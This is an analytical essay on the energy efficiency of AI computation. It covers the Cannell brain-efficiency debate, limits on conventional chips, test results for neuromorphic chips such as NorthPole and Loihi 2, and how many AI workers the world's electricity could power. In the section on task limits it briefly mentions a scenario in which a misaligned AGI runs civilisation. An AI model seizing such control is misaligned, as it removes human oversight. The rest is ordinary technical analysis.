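In April 2023 a LessWrong contributor who writes as DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. The reply rejects each of the extra energy requirements that Cannell adds to the Landauer minimum. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Multiplication need not be analog, and a digital 8-bit multiplication has a thermodynamic minimum below 0.32 eV, against roughly 6,000 eV in Cannell's calculation. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

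Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This makes the two positions largely compatible. At 20 watts and 10^15 operations a second, the brain uses about 7 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit on each operation. That roughly matches the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which Cannell had set out to refute. Cannell gets a much smaller gap because he counts noise, precision and wiring as unavoidable. The physicist Jess Riedel also considers it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020).

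The remaining question was whether Cannell had the practical limits right. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) offered to reward technical reviews that moved the debate forward, whichever side they took. He found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it relied on exotic machines that Cannell had excluded.

The most damaging objections concerned the wires. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that chips waste energy on wiring because of an engineering compromise. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is far easier to build. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly a million times more energy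 than necessary. Byrnes's own estimate of the losses on real chips is close to Cannell's supposed minimum, but he considers the match a coincidence.

Another contributor checked Cannell's lower bound, about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, against a real cable. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS paper, had suggested this kind of check. On the manufacturer's figures, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 5-gigahertz signal would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, so a product on sale appeared to use 200 times less energy than the bound allowed.

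In July 2023 the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes of $150 each for Erdil, Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil's was for a separate post on the time and energy needed to erase a bit. Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman on the subject, had once given a talk on Cannell's views but was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

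Byrnes describes several ways to lower wire voltages, including tiny voltage converters beside each transistor and new kinds of switch that work at about a millivolt. Some have worked in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect factories to adopt them soon, so the contest did not show that much better chips are coming soon. Cannell's claim is therefore weak as a law of physics but much stronger as a description of how engineers make chips today.

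### How much better ordinary chips could get

Ho and colleagues tried to calculate where improvements in conventional chips will stop. They assume that the energy of an operation has two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range of plausible best values. For example, a switch might use between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and the voltage might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. An operation on 4-bit numbers would need between 30 and 3,000 switches. With the middle value of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. They also checked leakage, the current that slips through transistors that are switched off, and found that it should be negligible.

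They then drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, an operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer minimum for one bit, so the limits of transistors and wires would stop improvement long before thermodynamic limits did.

To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's rated efficiency. Four years of 40% annual improvements would have raised efficiency nearly fourfold, leaving the ceiling about 50 times higher. At the same pace, chips would reach it in about 12 more years.

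That factor of 50 is very uncertain. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining room for improvement could easily be as little as tenfold or as much as 270-fold.

| | 16-bit operations per joule | Multiple of an H100's rating |
|---|---|---|
| H100 answering chatbot queries, with server and cooling | 7 × 10^10 | 0.05 |
| H100 at its rated peak | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Leading chip in late 2026, extrapolated at 40% a year | 5 × 10^12 | 4 |
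| Brain, at 10^15 operations a second (precision uncertain) | 5 × 10^13 | 36 |
| Ceiling for ordinary chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 |

On these figures, the efficiency ceiling for ordinary chips is higher than the brain's efficiency. A chip at the ceiling could perform 10^15 operations a second on about 3.5 watts with 16-bit numbers, or 0.2 watts with 4-bit ones. The physics of transistors doesn't seem to prevent ordinary chips from matching the brain's efficiency at arithmetic.

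Memory is a harder problem. Ho and colleagues base their wire lengths mainly on arithmetic circuits, and they acknowledge that fetching data from memory involves longer wires. Today, reading one 4-bit number from a separate memory chip takes as much energy as nearly 100,000 operations would use at the ceiling. A chip could approach the ceiling only by using each number it reads a great many times, or by storing numbers much closer to the arithmetic circuits.

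### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased a bit would avoid the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed for each erasure. Such reversible computers would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and would recover the energy in their circuits instead of turning it into heat. Carlsmith notes that, in theory, even very complicated calculations need few erasures. But Cannell points out that the machine would have to store its intermediate results, that errors would build up, and that correcting them would mean erasing bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, reports that his colleagues consider the idea "a non-starter". Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their ceiling, and it would be unwise to count on it for early AGI.

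### Tasks that need less than a brain

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough for a task, which may be more than the task needs. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that 100,000 bricks can span the river, but a better design might use far fewer. Evolution had to build brains that could grow, feed themselves and fit inside a skull, starting from whatever earlier animals had. A reader of Cannell's post objected similarly that asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain always gives the answer "one brain".

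Language models already do some work with much less computation than the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second. Based on the figures Epoch AI used to count OpenAI's digital workers, GPT-5 would need 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 operations a second to keep pace with human thought. That is at most 1/200 of the brain estimate, not counting the computation an agent uses to reread text. Even at the highest token count based on METR's tests, GPT-5 would use no more than about a sixth of the brain estimate. Tasks that GPT-5 could not do may well need more computation.

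## What is neuromorphic hardware, and how much electricity has it saved in tests?

Neuromorphic chips copy the brain by keeping memory next to computation, by using spikes, or both. Some designs also calculate with electric currents instead of digital numbers.

Engineers have tested neuromorphic chips mostly on small models. In these tests, the chips used anywhere from a thousandth as much electricity as an ordinary chip to four times as much. Much of that range comes from differences in what the ordinary chip was doing during the comparison.

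### Memory beside the arithmetic

A graphics processor has far fewer cores than a network has neurons, so each core processes many neurons in turn. As *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* explains, the core has to fetch a neuron's values from memory and send them back every time it switches. A biological neuron holds its own values. Giving every artificial neuron its own processor would be wasteful, so digital neuromorphic chips instead have a small memory next to each core for the group of neurons it handles.

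NorthPole, a research chip from IBM, works this way and uses no spikes. It has 256 cores in a 16-by-16 grid, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory. The model's weights (its parameters) and the stored results for each user's conversation stay on the chip.

The figures from Ho and colleagues show roughly how much energy this saves. Reading a 4-bit weight from a separate memory chip takes 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 femtojoules. Moving it across just one core, a sixteenth of the chip's width, takes 4 × 600 ÷ 16 = 150 femtojoules. The arithmetic takes about another 150 femtojoules in either case.

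One user: (20,000 + 150) ÷ (150 + 150) = 67 times less energy

64 users sharing each reading: (20,000 ÷ 64 + 150) ÷ (150 + 150) = 1.5 times less energy

This leaves out the energy used by the memory cells and by reading each user's conversation. Even so, an ordinary chip that shares each weight among 64 users already saves nearly all the energy that local memory is meant to save.

### Spikes

A spiking neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Its circuits do very little between spikes. A simple spike also saves a multiplication, because the receiving neuron only has to add the connection's weight to its total.

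Intel's research chip Loihi 2 combines spikes with local memory. Each of its 120 cores can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, and the cores send each other only nonzero messages. Its spikes can also carry a number, which makes it easier to run ordinary neural networks. Intel has used these chips to build Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl's brain.

The saving depends on how often the neurons fire. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing spiking models, assumes that a multiplication plus an addition takes 4.6 picojoules, an addition alone takes 0.9, and reading one bit from an on-chip cache takes 3.12. (A picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules.) If a spiking network takes four time steps to process an input, and a tenth of its connections carry a spike at each step, the average connection does 0.4 additions, which take 0.36 picojoules. The arithmetic in an ordinary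 network would take 4.6 picojoules per connection, about 13 times as much.

Including the energy needed to read the weights cuts the saving from 13-fold to about threefold. Reading one 8-bit weight takes 25 picojoules, so the ordinary network uses 29.6 picojoules per connection and the spiking one uses 0.4 × 25.9, or about 10. If 30% of the connections carried a spike at each step, the spiking network would use 31 picojoules and save nothing.

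### Multiplying with currents

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that analog circuits can avoid some of the energy that digital chips use for switching and moving data. For neural networks, the usual analog device is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight, and the voltage on each row represents an input. The current through each resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the rows add up in the column wire.

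To calculate 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, for example, the grid could apply 0.1 and 0.2 volts to resistors of 3 and 4 microsiemens. The resulting currents of 0.3 and 0.8 microamps add up in the column to 1.1 microamps, which represents 11. A large grid does thousands of these multiplications at once without moving any weights. According to *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, engineers set the resistors once and can use them for the life of the model.

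*Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes an analog system for speech recognition, with 45 million weights spread over five chips. The most efficient chip reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times an H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic. Analog arithmetic is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic, so the real advantage is smaller.

Analog grids also need digital circuits around them, and converting a current back into a digital number takes a lot of power and chip area. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that if only part of a model runs on the grids, conversion and the remaining digital work can still account for most of the total energy use. Even if the grids handled the work that accounts for 90% of a model's energy use, and used no energy themselves, the whole system would still use a tenth as much energy as before.

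### A language model on NorthPole

The best-known result for a language model comes from IBM. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards drew 672 watts and generated 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users. IBM's headline figure, 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100, compares NorthPole serving those 28 users with an H100 serving one.

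| Chip | Users at once | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 42.2 | — |
| H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 73-fold |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 8.8-fold |
| A100 | 64 | 8.0 | 5.3-fold |
| L4 | 64 | 19.2 | 2.2-fold |

Even NorthPole's 2.2-fold advantage over the L4, a small Nvidia chip designed for inference, comes from an imperfect comparison. Appuswamy and colleagues couldn't measure how a GPU's power varied with the number of users, so they used one power figure for each GPU at every load, which probably makes the lightly loaded GPUs look worse than they were. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for intermediate results while the GPUs used 16-bit ones, because the 4-bit software for GPUs didn't exist.

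IBM made NorthPole with a 12-nanometre process, which is older than the processes behind all four GPUs, so a modern version should do better. NorthPole also gave each user a token about every millisecond, compared with every 46 milliseconds on the fully loaded L4. The larger ratios are the relevant ones for a customer who needs that speed.

The 672 watts covers only the cards. A year later, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) measured a larger system with its servers included. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 84 cards in six servers, which together drew 10 kilowatts. The cards had a budget of 50 watts each, or 4.2 kilowatts in total, so the servers and fans used more than half the power.

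That system produced about 9,600 tokens a second for 28 users, just under one token per joule. Even counting only the cards' electricity, it produced about 2.3 tokens per joule, an eighteenth of the earlier figure, for a model less than three times as large. Part of the loss comes from the larger model's use of 8-bit numbers for intermediate results. Idle cards are another likely cause. Each token passes through a chain of more than 80 cards, and with only 28 users, most of them are probably unused at any given moment.

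DeBole and colleagues give no GPU comparison. We can make a rough one by dividing the 2024 GPU results by 2.7 to account for the larger model, and again by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data centre. An H100 with 16 users would then produce about 0.7 tokens per joule, and an L4 with 64 users about 2.9. NorthPole produces just under one, so on this estimate it has no clear efficiency advantage over busy ordinary chips, though it remains far faster for each user.

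### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a much smaller model, with 370 million parameters, designed to avoid matrix multiplication. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale, so the chip can do most of the calculation by adding and subtracting. The model ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips and used 405 millijoules per token when writing text for one user. Two models of similar size used between about 720 and 1,200 millijoules per token, or 1.8 to 3 times as much, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt computer for devices such as robots. Loihi 2 was also almost three times as fast.

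The comparison leaves out the layers that turn words into numbers and numbers back into words, which would need about seven more chips. The models on the Jetson also ran at 16-bit precision, which uses more energy. One of them, Qwen, averaged 51% on six language tests, against 40% for the model designed for Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues expect better training to close most of this gap.

They also report results for the same 370-million-parameter model on an H100, which show very clearly how much a GPU's efficiency depends on having enough work:

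| Task | Loihi 2 (millijoules per token) | H100 (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text for one user | 405 | about 10,000 |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt | 3.7 | 0.9 |

When the H100 generates text for one user, it produces one token at a time and most of its circuits sit idle. Loihi 2 uses a twenty-fourth as much energy per token on this task. When the H100 processes a long prompt, it can handle thousands of tokens together, and its energy per token falls about 11,000-fold. Loihi 2 then uses four times as much energy as the H100. Generating text for many users is a different task from processing one user's prompt, but both let a GPU reuse each weight it fetches. Agents also process more input tokens than they generate.

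*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger saving for Loihi 2, from an earlier study that found it used up to 10 times less energy than small GPUs. The difference may come from estimating the whole system's energy use from one chip. Abreu and colleagues first tested one block of their model on one chip and calculated that all 24 blocks would use 59 millijoules per token, a 12-fold saving. When they built the 24-chip system, they measured 405 millijoules per token. They expect better engineering to recover much of the lost saving.

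### Ratios in the thousands

The largest measured ratios come from very small tasks. *All On-Board* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used less than a thousandth of the energy of an Intel i7 laptop processor to learn CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The laptop processor drew 43 watts for a job that needs only a tiny network. The result matters for a small battery-powered robot, but a busy data centre doesn't run large processors on so little work.

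Simulations have shown even larger energy savings. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes an analog circuit for attention, the step in which a language model compares each new token with earlier ones. Attention is difficult for resistor grids because the model has to store new values for every token, and resistors wear out and are slow to rewrite. The circuit instead stores the values as charge on tiny capacitors. In the simulation, it used 40,000 times less energy than a Jetson Nano and 90,000 times less than an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers.

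Nobody had built the full circuit. The comparison covers only attention, in a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and the GPUs processed one sequence at a time. If attention used a third of a model's electricity, eliminating that use would make the whole model only 1.5 times as efficient. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that large overall savings would require improving every part. Digital control already uses about two-thirds of the energy in their design. The journal version, published a year later (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025), lowers the saving stated in the abstract from five orders of magnitude to four.

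Some claims that sound like energy savings are about speed. Chik (2026) reports on a Peking University chip that computes inside its memory, in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. The 478-fold figure compares the chip's speed with that of an Nvidia A100 when modelling brain structures. It does not measure the electricity needed to run a language model.

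Other reported savings depend on how engineers count operations. Intel rates Hala Point at 15 × 10^12 operations per joule, about 11 times the H100's 16-bit rating. According to eeNews Europe, that figure is for a network with only one in ten of the possible connections. If Intel counted the missing connections, the system performs at most 1.5 × 10^12 actual operations per joule, about the same as an H100. Skipping the operations for missing connections does save electricity, but only for models that work just as well with nine-tenths of their connections removed.

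| Hardware and task | Compared with | Energy saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 3-billion-parameter model | H100, one user | 73-fold | Appuswamy and colleagues |
| NorthPole, same model | L4, 64 users | 2.2-fold | Appuswamy and colleagues |
| Loihi 2, writing with a 370-million-parameter model | Jetson Orin Nano, one user | 1.8 to 3-fold | Abreu and colleagues |
| Loihi 2, reading long prompts with the same model | H100 | none (uses 4 times as much) | Abreu and colleagues |
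| Loihi 2, learning CartPole | Laptop processor | over 1,000-fold | *All On-Board* |
| Analog attention at GPT-2 size (simulated) | RTX 4090, one sequence | up to 90,000-fold | Leroux and colleagues |

### Doubts about spiking networks

Many studies of spiking language models estimate energy use without running the model on a neuromorphic chip, by counting its operations and multiplying by an assumed energy per operation. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025), for example, calculates that a spiking version of a 2.7-billion-parameter model would use up to 78.5% less energy than a version compressed by a standard method. The calculation includes an estimate of the energy used to move data, which many such studies omit.

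Leaving out the energy used by memory can reverse the result. *STEP* found that a spiking version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, used slightly less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers, but more in total once memory was included. Comparisons with full-precision ordinary models favor spiking models because full-precision arithmetic uses more energy.

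*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) finds from first principles that moving data often accounts for most of the energy used, and that spiking networks reduce that energy only if spikes are rare and the hardware can take advantage of their rarity. Ordinary networks can also skip zeros, and the study's comparison includes this, which removes part of spiking networks' apparent advantage.

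*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* concludes that the savings are most dependable in sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything. Speck, a vision chip described in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, runs on 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. A data centre full of AI workers is almost the opposite, since its owner tries to keep every chip busy.

### Would such chips limit an AI to fewer tasks?

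*Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, the LessWrong post that called for neuromorphic discoveries, also suggests that neuromorphic computing would make it harder for an AGI to do many tasks at once. The author took some hope from this, because a civilisation run by a misaligned AGI would then be more like humanity, with many individual minds.

The post gives no argument for the prediction, but there is a plausible one. A GPU can read a weight once and use it for hundreds of conversations. Hardware that stores each weight in its own physical synapse, as a brain does, can process only one signal through each synapse at a time.

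The tests suggest that these chips need many tasks at once to be efficient, just as GPUs do. NorthPole handles 28 conversations by passing them through a chain of cards, so that one card processes one user's token while the next card processes another's. Loihi 2 would benefit from the same approach. When it generates text for one user, only one of its 24 chips works at a time, and the others still draw power. When it processes a prompt, tokens follow each other through all the chips, and the energy per token is about a hundred times lower.

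The main limit is memory. NorthPole serves 28 users with 2,048 tokens of text each, or 14 users with 4,096, about 57,000 tokens in total either way. Couch's coding agent processed about 25,000 tokens per request. If the same trade-off holds for longer texts, two agents like his would fill a 10-kilowatt system, even with a model far weaker than the one he used. So the author is partly right about current hardware, although a company could run more tasks by buying more chips.

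More chips would not necessarily mean more individual minds. Conversations on the same GPU are already separate, since they share the model's weights but not each other's text. Copies of a model on separate neuromorphic chips would also start with identical weights, and would become different individuals only if each chip kept learning from its own experience.

### Obstacles to wider use

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no neuromorphic chip can run a frontier model, and that the largest spiking language models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of today's deployed models. It predicts that neuromorphic chips will first be useful for small models on phones and other devices. The larger version of SpikingBrain, a spiking model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has 76 billion parameters, but the biggest tests ran on clusters of data-centre GPUs,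 according to *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026). Its gains on long prompts are therefore evidence for better software on ordinary chips.

Memory capacity is the most obvious obstacle. NorthPole has 224 megabytes on a chip of 800 square millimetres, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes in separate memory chips. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fill the core memory of about 2,600 NorthPole chips, leaving no room for users' conversations. Under IBM's plan, even OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in 28 servers. On-chip memory also costs more than memory in separate chips.

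Training is a harder problem. Developers train a network by working out how a small change in each weight would change the output. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one. There are ways around this, but nobody has used them to train a spiking model at the scale of a leading one. NorthPole avoids the problem by running ordinary models and leaving training to GPUs. Adapting the 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole's lower precision took eight H100s up to two weeks. Chips like this save no electricity on training and experiments, which took more than half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

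The software is also immature. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for the chip and replace two standard mathematical functions with approximations. Adding up the values in a layer also required special neurons, because each neuron has access only to its own state. Companies that use GPUs get ready-made software for all of this.

Analog chips also have manufacturing problems. Wire resistance distorts the currents in a large grid, so Leroux and colleagues limit theirs to 64 rows and 64 columns. Their silicon capacitors lose their charge within milliseconds, and the compact version of the design relies on a new kind of transistor. NorthPole and Loihi 2 avoid these problems by using ordinary digital circuits, but both are still research chips.

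### Chips with the model built in

Chips can achieve some of the same savings without imitating the brain. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas that has Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wired permanently into its circuits, so it never has to fetch the model's weights. It reportedly writes about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly 10 times as fast as GPUs running the same model, on about a tenth of the power. This doesn't imply a hundredfold saving per token, because the speed is for one user, not the chip's total output. Another design, which nobody has built, would put the weights in a chip's metal wiring, and its designers predict a thousandfold saving over GPUs.

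Chips with a built-in model do not use spikes and cannot learn. Their main disadvantage is that a new model needs a new chip. The lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, so if a company waited a year for its chips, a newer model on ordinary hardware might cancel much of the saving. A built-in model makes more sense for work that stays the same for years and that an existing model already does well enough.

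Groq and Cerebras put large amounts of memory on their digital AI processors to reduce data movement, while still letting customers change the model. Reduced data movement is the most useful feature of neuromorphic hardware for language models, and it is already spreading to ordinary chips.

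## How many AI workers could the world's electricity run?

Whether an AGI economy would need the savings that neuromorphic chips promise depends on how many AI workers it ran and how much electricity each one used. Ember puts world generation in 2025 at 31,779 TWh. An AI worker that used 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, the estimate derived from token prices, would use 5,000 kWh in a working year of 250 days:

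31,779 billion kWh ÷ 5,000 kWh = 6.4 billion AI workers

AI could never use all of the world's electricity, because homes, factories and hospitals would still need some. A tenth is a more reasonable allowance, and it would run about 640 million AI workers. That tenth is 3,178 TWh, which is more than six times what all data centres used in 2025 and exceeds the 2,778 TWh that Ember counts from all the world's solar power.

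| Electricity use of one AI worker | kWh per workday | AI workers on all the world's electricity | AI workers on a tenth of it | Share of world electricity needed for 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, a brain's power | 0.7 | 181 billion | 18 billion | 2% |
| OpenAI's digital workers, running the model only | 2.6 | 49 billion | 4.9 billion | 7% |
| The same, with training and research | 6 | 21 billion | 2.1 billion | 17% |
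| Estimate from token prices | 20 | 6.4 billion | 640 million | 57% |
| 1 kilowatt round the clock | 35 | 3.6 billion | 360 million | 99% |
| 1 megawatt round the clock | 35,000 | 3.6 million | 360,000 | about 1,000 times all of it |

The megawatt row represents a very inefficient first AGI. A single copy of Cannell's brain-sized model would draw about a megawatt if it had the hardware to itself. At 7 cents per kWh, the electricity for one workday would cost about $2,450, or some $300 for each hour of work. Companies would pay that for a few jobs. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says some people, including new researchers at OpenAI, earn more than $1,000 an hour. A megawatt AGI might therefore do valuable research, but it could not run an economy.

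At the other efficiencies, even the electricity that AI uses now would support a large workforce. AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, enough to run 34 million AI workers at 20 kWh per workday, or about 110 million at 6 kWh, if the centres did nothing else.

### Matching the human workforce

The calculation can also start from the number of workers and find how efficient each one would have to be. UN News (2026) gives the International Labour Organization's projection for this year, which is that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be out of work. That implies a labour force of 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have jobs. To match them on a tenth of today's electricity, each AI worker could use at most

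3,178 billion kWh ÷ 3.6 billion = 880 kWh a year

or 3.5 kWh per workday. Averaged over the whole year, this break-even figure is 100 watts, the same as a human body and five times as much as a brain. Losses between the power station and the data centre would bring it down to about 3.2 kWh at the data centre's meter.

The 20 kWh estimate is nearly six times this limit. If efficiency improved only by the 40% a year that leading chips have been gaining, closing the gap would take a little over five years. At the tenfold annual gain that the IEA estimates for whole AI tasks, it would take about nine months. An AI worker that drew a kilowatt round the clock would need a tenfold improvement, and the megawatt AGI would need a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary chips can improve only about 50-fold, so better software would have to supply the remaining 200-fold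 or so for the megawatt AGI.

### Which chips could reach the break-even?

Ordinary chips are close to the electricity limit for tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI's digital workers use 2.6 kWh per workday, which is within the limit, but including training and research raises this to 6 kWh, which is over it.

The agent benchmark from Artificial Analysis is more favourable to new hardware. It implies that one coding agent uses about 0.3 kWh over eight hours on Nvidia's GB300, so 3.5 kWh would run 11 agents for that long. On the older H200, 3.5 kWh would be less than half of what one agent needs for the same eight hours. Whether 11 agents could do one person's job depends more on the quality of the agents than on the efficiency of the chips.

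*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, arrives at a similar figure from the brain. It considers a current server with eight graphics processors, which draws about 12 kilowatts and is rated at 3 × 10^16 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. It takes Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second as enough to match a brain. A person works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one takes an average of 2.3 × 10^14 operations a second:

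3 × 10^16 ÷ 2.3 × 10^14 = 130 workers per server

12,000 watts ÷ 130 = 92 watts per worker

That is 3.2 kWh per workday, just inside the limit, but this assumes that the server runs at its rated speed all year. At 10% of that speed, which Epoch AI considers realistic for chatbot queries, the same server would replace only 13 workers and use up to 920 watts for each. Carlsmith's brain estimate is even less certain. An AGI on ordinary chips could therefore meet the limit, but the first one may not.

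Current neuromorphic hardware is no closer to meeting the allowance. IBM's larger NorthPole system draws 10 kilowatts for 28 users, or 2.9 kWh each over eight hours, excluding cooling. That would be low enough if each AI worker needed only an 8-billion-parameter model and about 2,000 tokens of text. But the system's memory would hold only two agents like Couch's, and each would use 40 kWh in a workday. A future chip that combined the brain's efficiency with enough memory for a capable model would use only a fifth of the allowance.

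AI doesn't need to be as efficient as the brain. A reader of Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently per calorie. A jet can still be cheaper to run and much faster because its fuel is so easy to get. The reader argued that brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas a person can put another 200 watts through a graphics processor for almost nothing.

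### Cannell's billions and his trillion

Cannell concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that the world could power billions of brain-sized agents at a kilowatt each "without dramatically increasing total world power production". He expects better software and neuromorphic computing to eventually lower the requirement to about 10 watts per agent, which would allow up to a trillion agents on the power supply of the near future.

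Neither claim fits the electricity figures:

2 billion agents × 1 kilowatt = 2,000 gigawatts, or 55% of average world generation

1 trillion agents × 10 watts = 10,000 gigawatts, or 2.8 times average world generation

At 1 kilowatt each, two billion agents, the fewest that "billions" can mean, would use more than half of the electricity the world generates today. Increasing generation by a tenth, if that counts as undramatic, would power about 360 million agents. At 10 watts each, today's generation could power 360 billion.

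Cannell may have been thinking of all energy, not just electricity. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's figure of 655 exajoules for world energy consumption in 2025, an average of about 21,000 gigawatts. Two billion one-kilowatt agents would use a tenth of that, and a trillion ten-watt agents about half. But chips run on electricity, and power stations could not convert all of that energy into electricity, so this reading makes the claims look better than they are.

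His replies to readers are more cautious. In one, he says that the world's power supply could not support much more computing by artificial networks than human brains already do. That estimate is more accurate but may still be too high, because eight billion agents at a kilowatt each, one for every person alive, would need 8,000 gigawatts, more than twice what the world now generates.

However, only about 820 million of these agents could match the human workforce. An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, 4.4 times as many as a full-time employee, so it counts as 4.4 AI workers. Together, the 820 million agents would use 7,200 TWh a year, or 23% of world generation. Cannell's claim about billions of agents is wrong for electricity, but the kilowatt per agent it assumes is less than two and a half times the break-even.

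The brain row of the table is conservative for the same reason. A chip as efficient as a brain could do other jobs during the nights and weekends when a human worker is off. A tenth of the world's electricity would then support about 80 billion AI workers instead of 18 billion.

### Part of the work, or many times all of it

The first AGI is unlikely to replace everyone at once, so the next table covers different shares of today's human work that AI might do and of today's electricity that it might use. Each entry is the most electricity an AI worker could use, in kWh per workday. The 3% column corresponds to the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2030.

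| AI does the equivalent of | On 1% of electricity | On 3% | On 10% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's human work | 3.5 | 11 | 35 | 106 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 21 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 10 times today's human work | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.1 |

A tenth of the world's electricity would be enough for AI to do a tenth of human work, even if each AI worker drew a kilowatt around the clock. At 6 kWh per workday, including training, AI workers could do nearly a fifth of all human work on 3% of the world's electricity, or about a twentieth at 20 kWh per workday.

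The bottom row matters because a growing economy could use far more AI workers than there are people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that nobody can manufacture human workers, which limits how many factories are worth building. Robots and AI would remove that limit. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved to those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before human workers ran short. AI would then be doing about 19 times today's human work. To fit that into a tenth of today's electricity, each AI worker would have to use less than 0.2 kWh per workday, about a quarter of what a brain uses. But an economy that had grown 20-fold would also have built more power stations, so more electricity would be available.

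Households could want more AI workers too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of a robot nanny that gives each child constant individual attention. Human nannies would have to work in shifts to do that, and few parents could pay for it. He then estimates how many AI workers each person could have if computers and robots were as efficient as biology. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5 to 10% of it would give each person at least a million watts. A million watts would run 50,000 brain equivalents at 20 watts each, or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each.

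Shulman is describing mature technology, not early AGI. Any electricity supply would be too small for some number of AI workers. But an economy with enough electricity for only 99 AI workers per person, rather than 100, could still run on those 99.

### Electricity for robots

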